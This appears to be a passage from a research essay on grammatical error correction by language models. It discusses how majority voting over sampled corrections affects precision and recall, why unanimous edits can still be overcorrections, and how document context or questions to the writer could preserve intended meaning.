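Voting raised precision and F0.5 but lowered recall in every row. For Llama on the web pages, it removed nearly half of the correct edits. On JFLEG, a third English test whose references include rewriting for fluency, the best threshold was only one to three votes, and F0.5 fell for two of these three models. Whether a stylistic edit counts as an overcorrection can depend on the test.

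Voting measures how consistently the model makes an edit. An edit that the model makes in half of its samples will appear in all eight only 0.4% of the time (0.5⁸), while one it makes in 99% of samples will appear in all eight 92% of the time. If the model nearly always deletes "the" from "I like the ice cream", voting is unlikely to prevent that edit, even when the writer means a particular dessert, because all eight samples share the model's assumptions. The same problem arises when one model checks a proof repeatedly.

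On web pages, all three models used a threshold of eight, so every remaining edit was unanimous. About 60% of these edits still matched no reference. Some were probably valid corrections that the references lacked, but unanimity does not prove that an edit fixes an error.

The sentence with "travelling" shows that an edit a model makes habitually can survive voting. The learner had written that when the semester starts, "students can not get away from the sunshine, beach, and travelling". The change to "traveling" remained at a threshold of four votes but disappeared at seven, leaving only the correct change from "start" to "starts". The reference also replaced "get away from" with "get over", which voting didn't recover. It is unclear whether it should have, because the student may have meant that these pleasures are hard to escape, give up or forget.

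Voting can discard an error that every sample corrects. Suppose five of eight samples change "this books" to "this book" and three change it to "these books". If an edit needs seven votes, neither passes and the error stays. Counting votes for the location separately from votes for the replacement would avoid this. The corrector could then flag the phrase without choosing singular or plural for the writer.

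### Giving the corrector more information

Filtering and voting use the information the model already has. To learn what the writer meant, a corrector needs more of the text or an answer from the writer.

Reading the whole document could settle many cases. An earlier sentence about two desserts would explain the article before "ice cream", and one about people standing at the back would explain "I sat in the talk". Consistent British spelling elsewhere would show that "travelling" is intentional. Bryant and colleagues report that several researchers have tried document-level correction but lack suitably structured datasets. People who judge corrections already use context this way. In *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024), when two edits conflicted, such as two ways of making a subject and verb agree, annotators accepted the one that fitted the surrounding text.

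If an essay uses "this books" once and the context doesn't show whether the writer meant one book or several, the corrector has to ask or guess. It needs to ask some questions only once per document, such as which dialect the writer uses and whether to improve the style or only correct errors. Questions about meaning interrupt the writer each time, so the corrector should ask them only when the possible answers lead to different edits. Disagreement between sampled corrections, with some choosing "this book" and others "these books", would be a useful sign of ambiguity, but the corrector would get no such warning if every sample deleted the article before "ice cream".

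The question should also be about the situation, not the grammar. A learner may not know the difference between "sat in" and "sat in on" but can easily say whether they meant that they had a seat. Models may need explicit instructions to ask, since those Chen and colleagues tested rarely pointed out missing information.

A corrector can save the writer time by offering alternatives, such as "this book" and "these books", and letting the writer choose. Rozovskaya and Roth's results suggest that current systems could supply such options, since performance stayed high when they considered any of a system's ten best versions. In presenting the work, they reported that the lower-ranked versions were no worse than the first and changed more of the vocabulary. But a list of ten rewrites would be tiring to read, and a learner might choose a fluent one with the wrong meaning. A short explanation of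 how the meanings differ would help more than extra options.

Standard tests give a corrector no credit for asking a question or offering a choice, because they compare a single output with fixed references. With more references, the tests would accept more valid corrections, although *MuCGEC* (2022), a Chinese collection with several references per sentence, found that annotators tended to submit just one even when the software allowed more. To test whether a corrector preserves intended meaning, researchers would have to show the edits to the original writers, before they forget what they meant, and ask which ones changed it.
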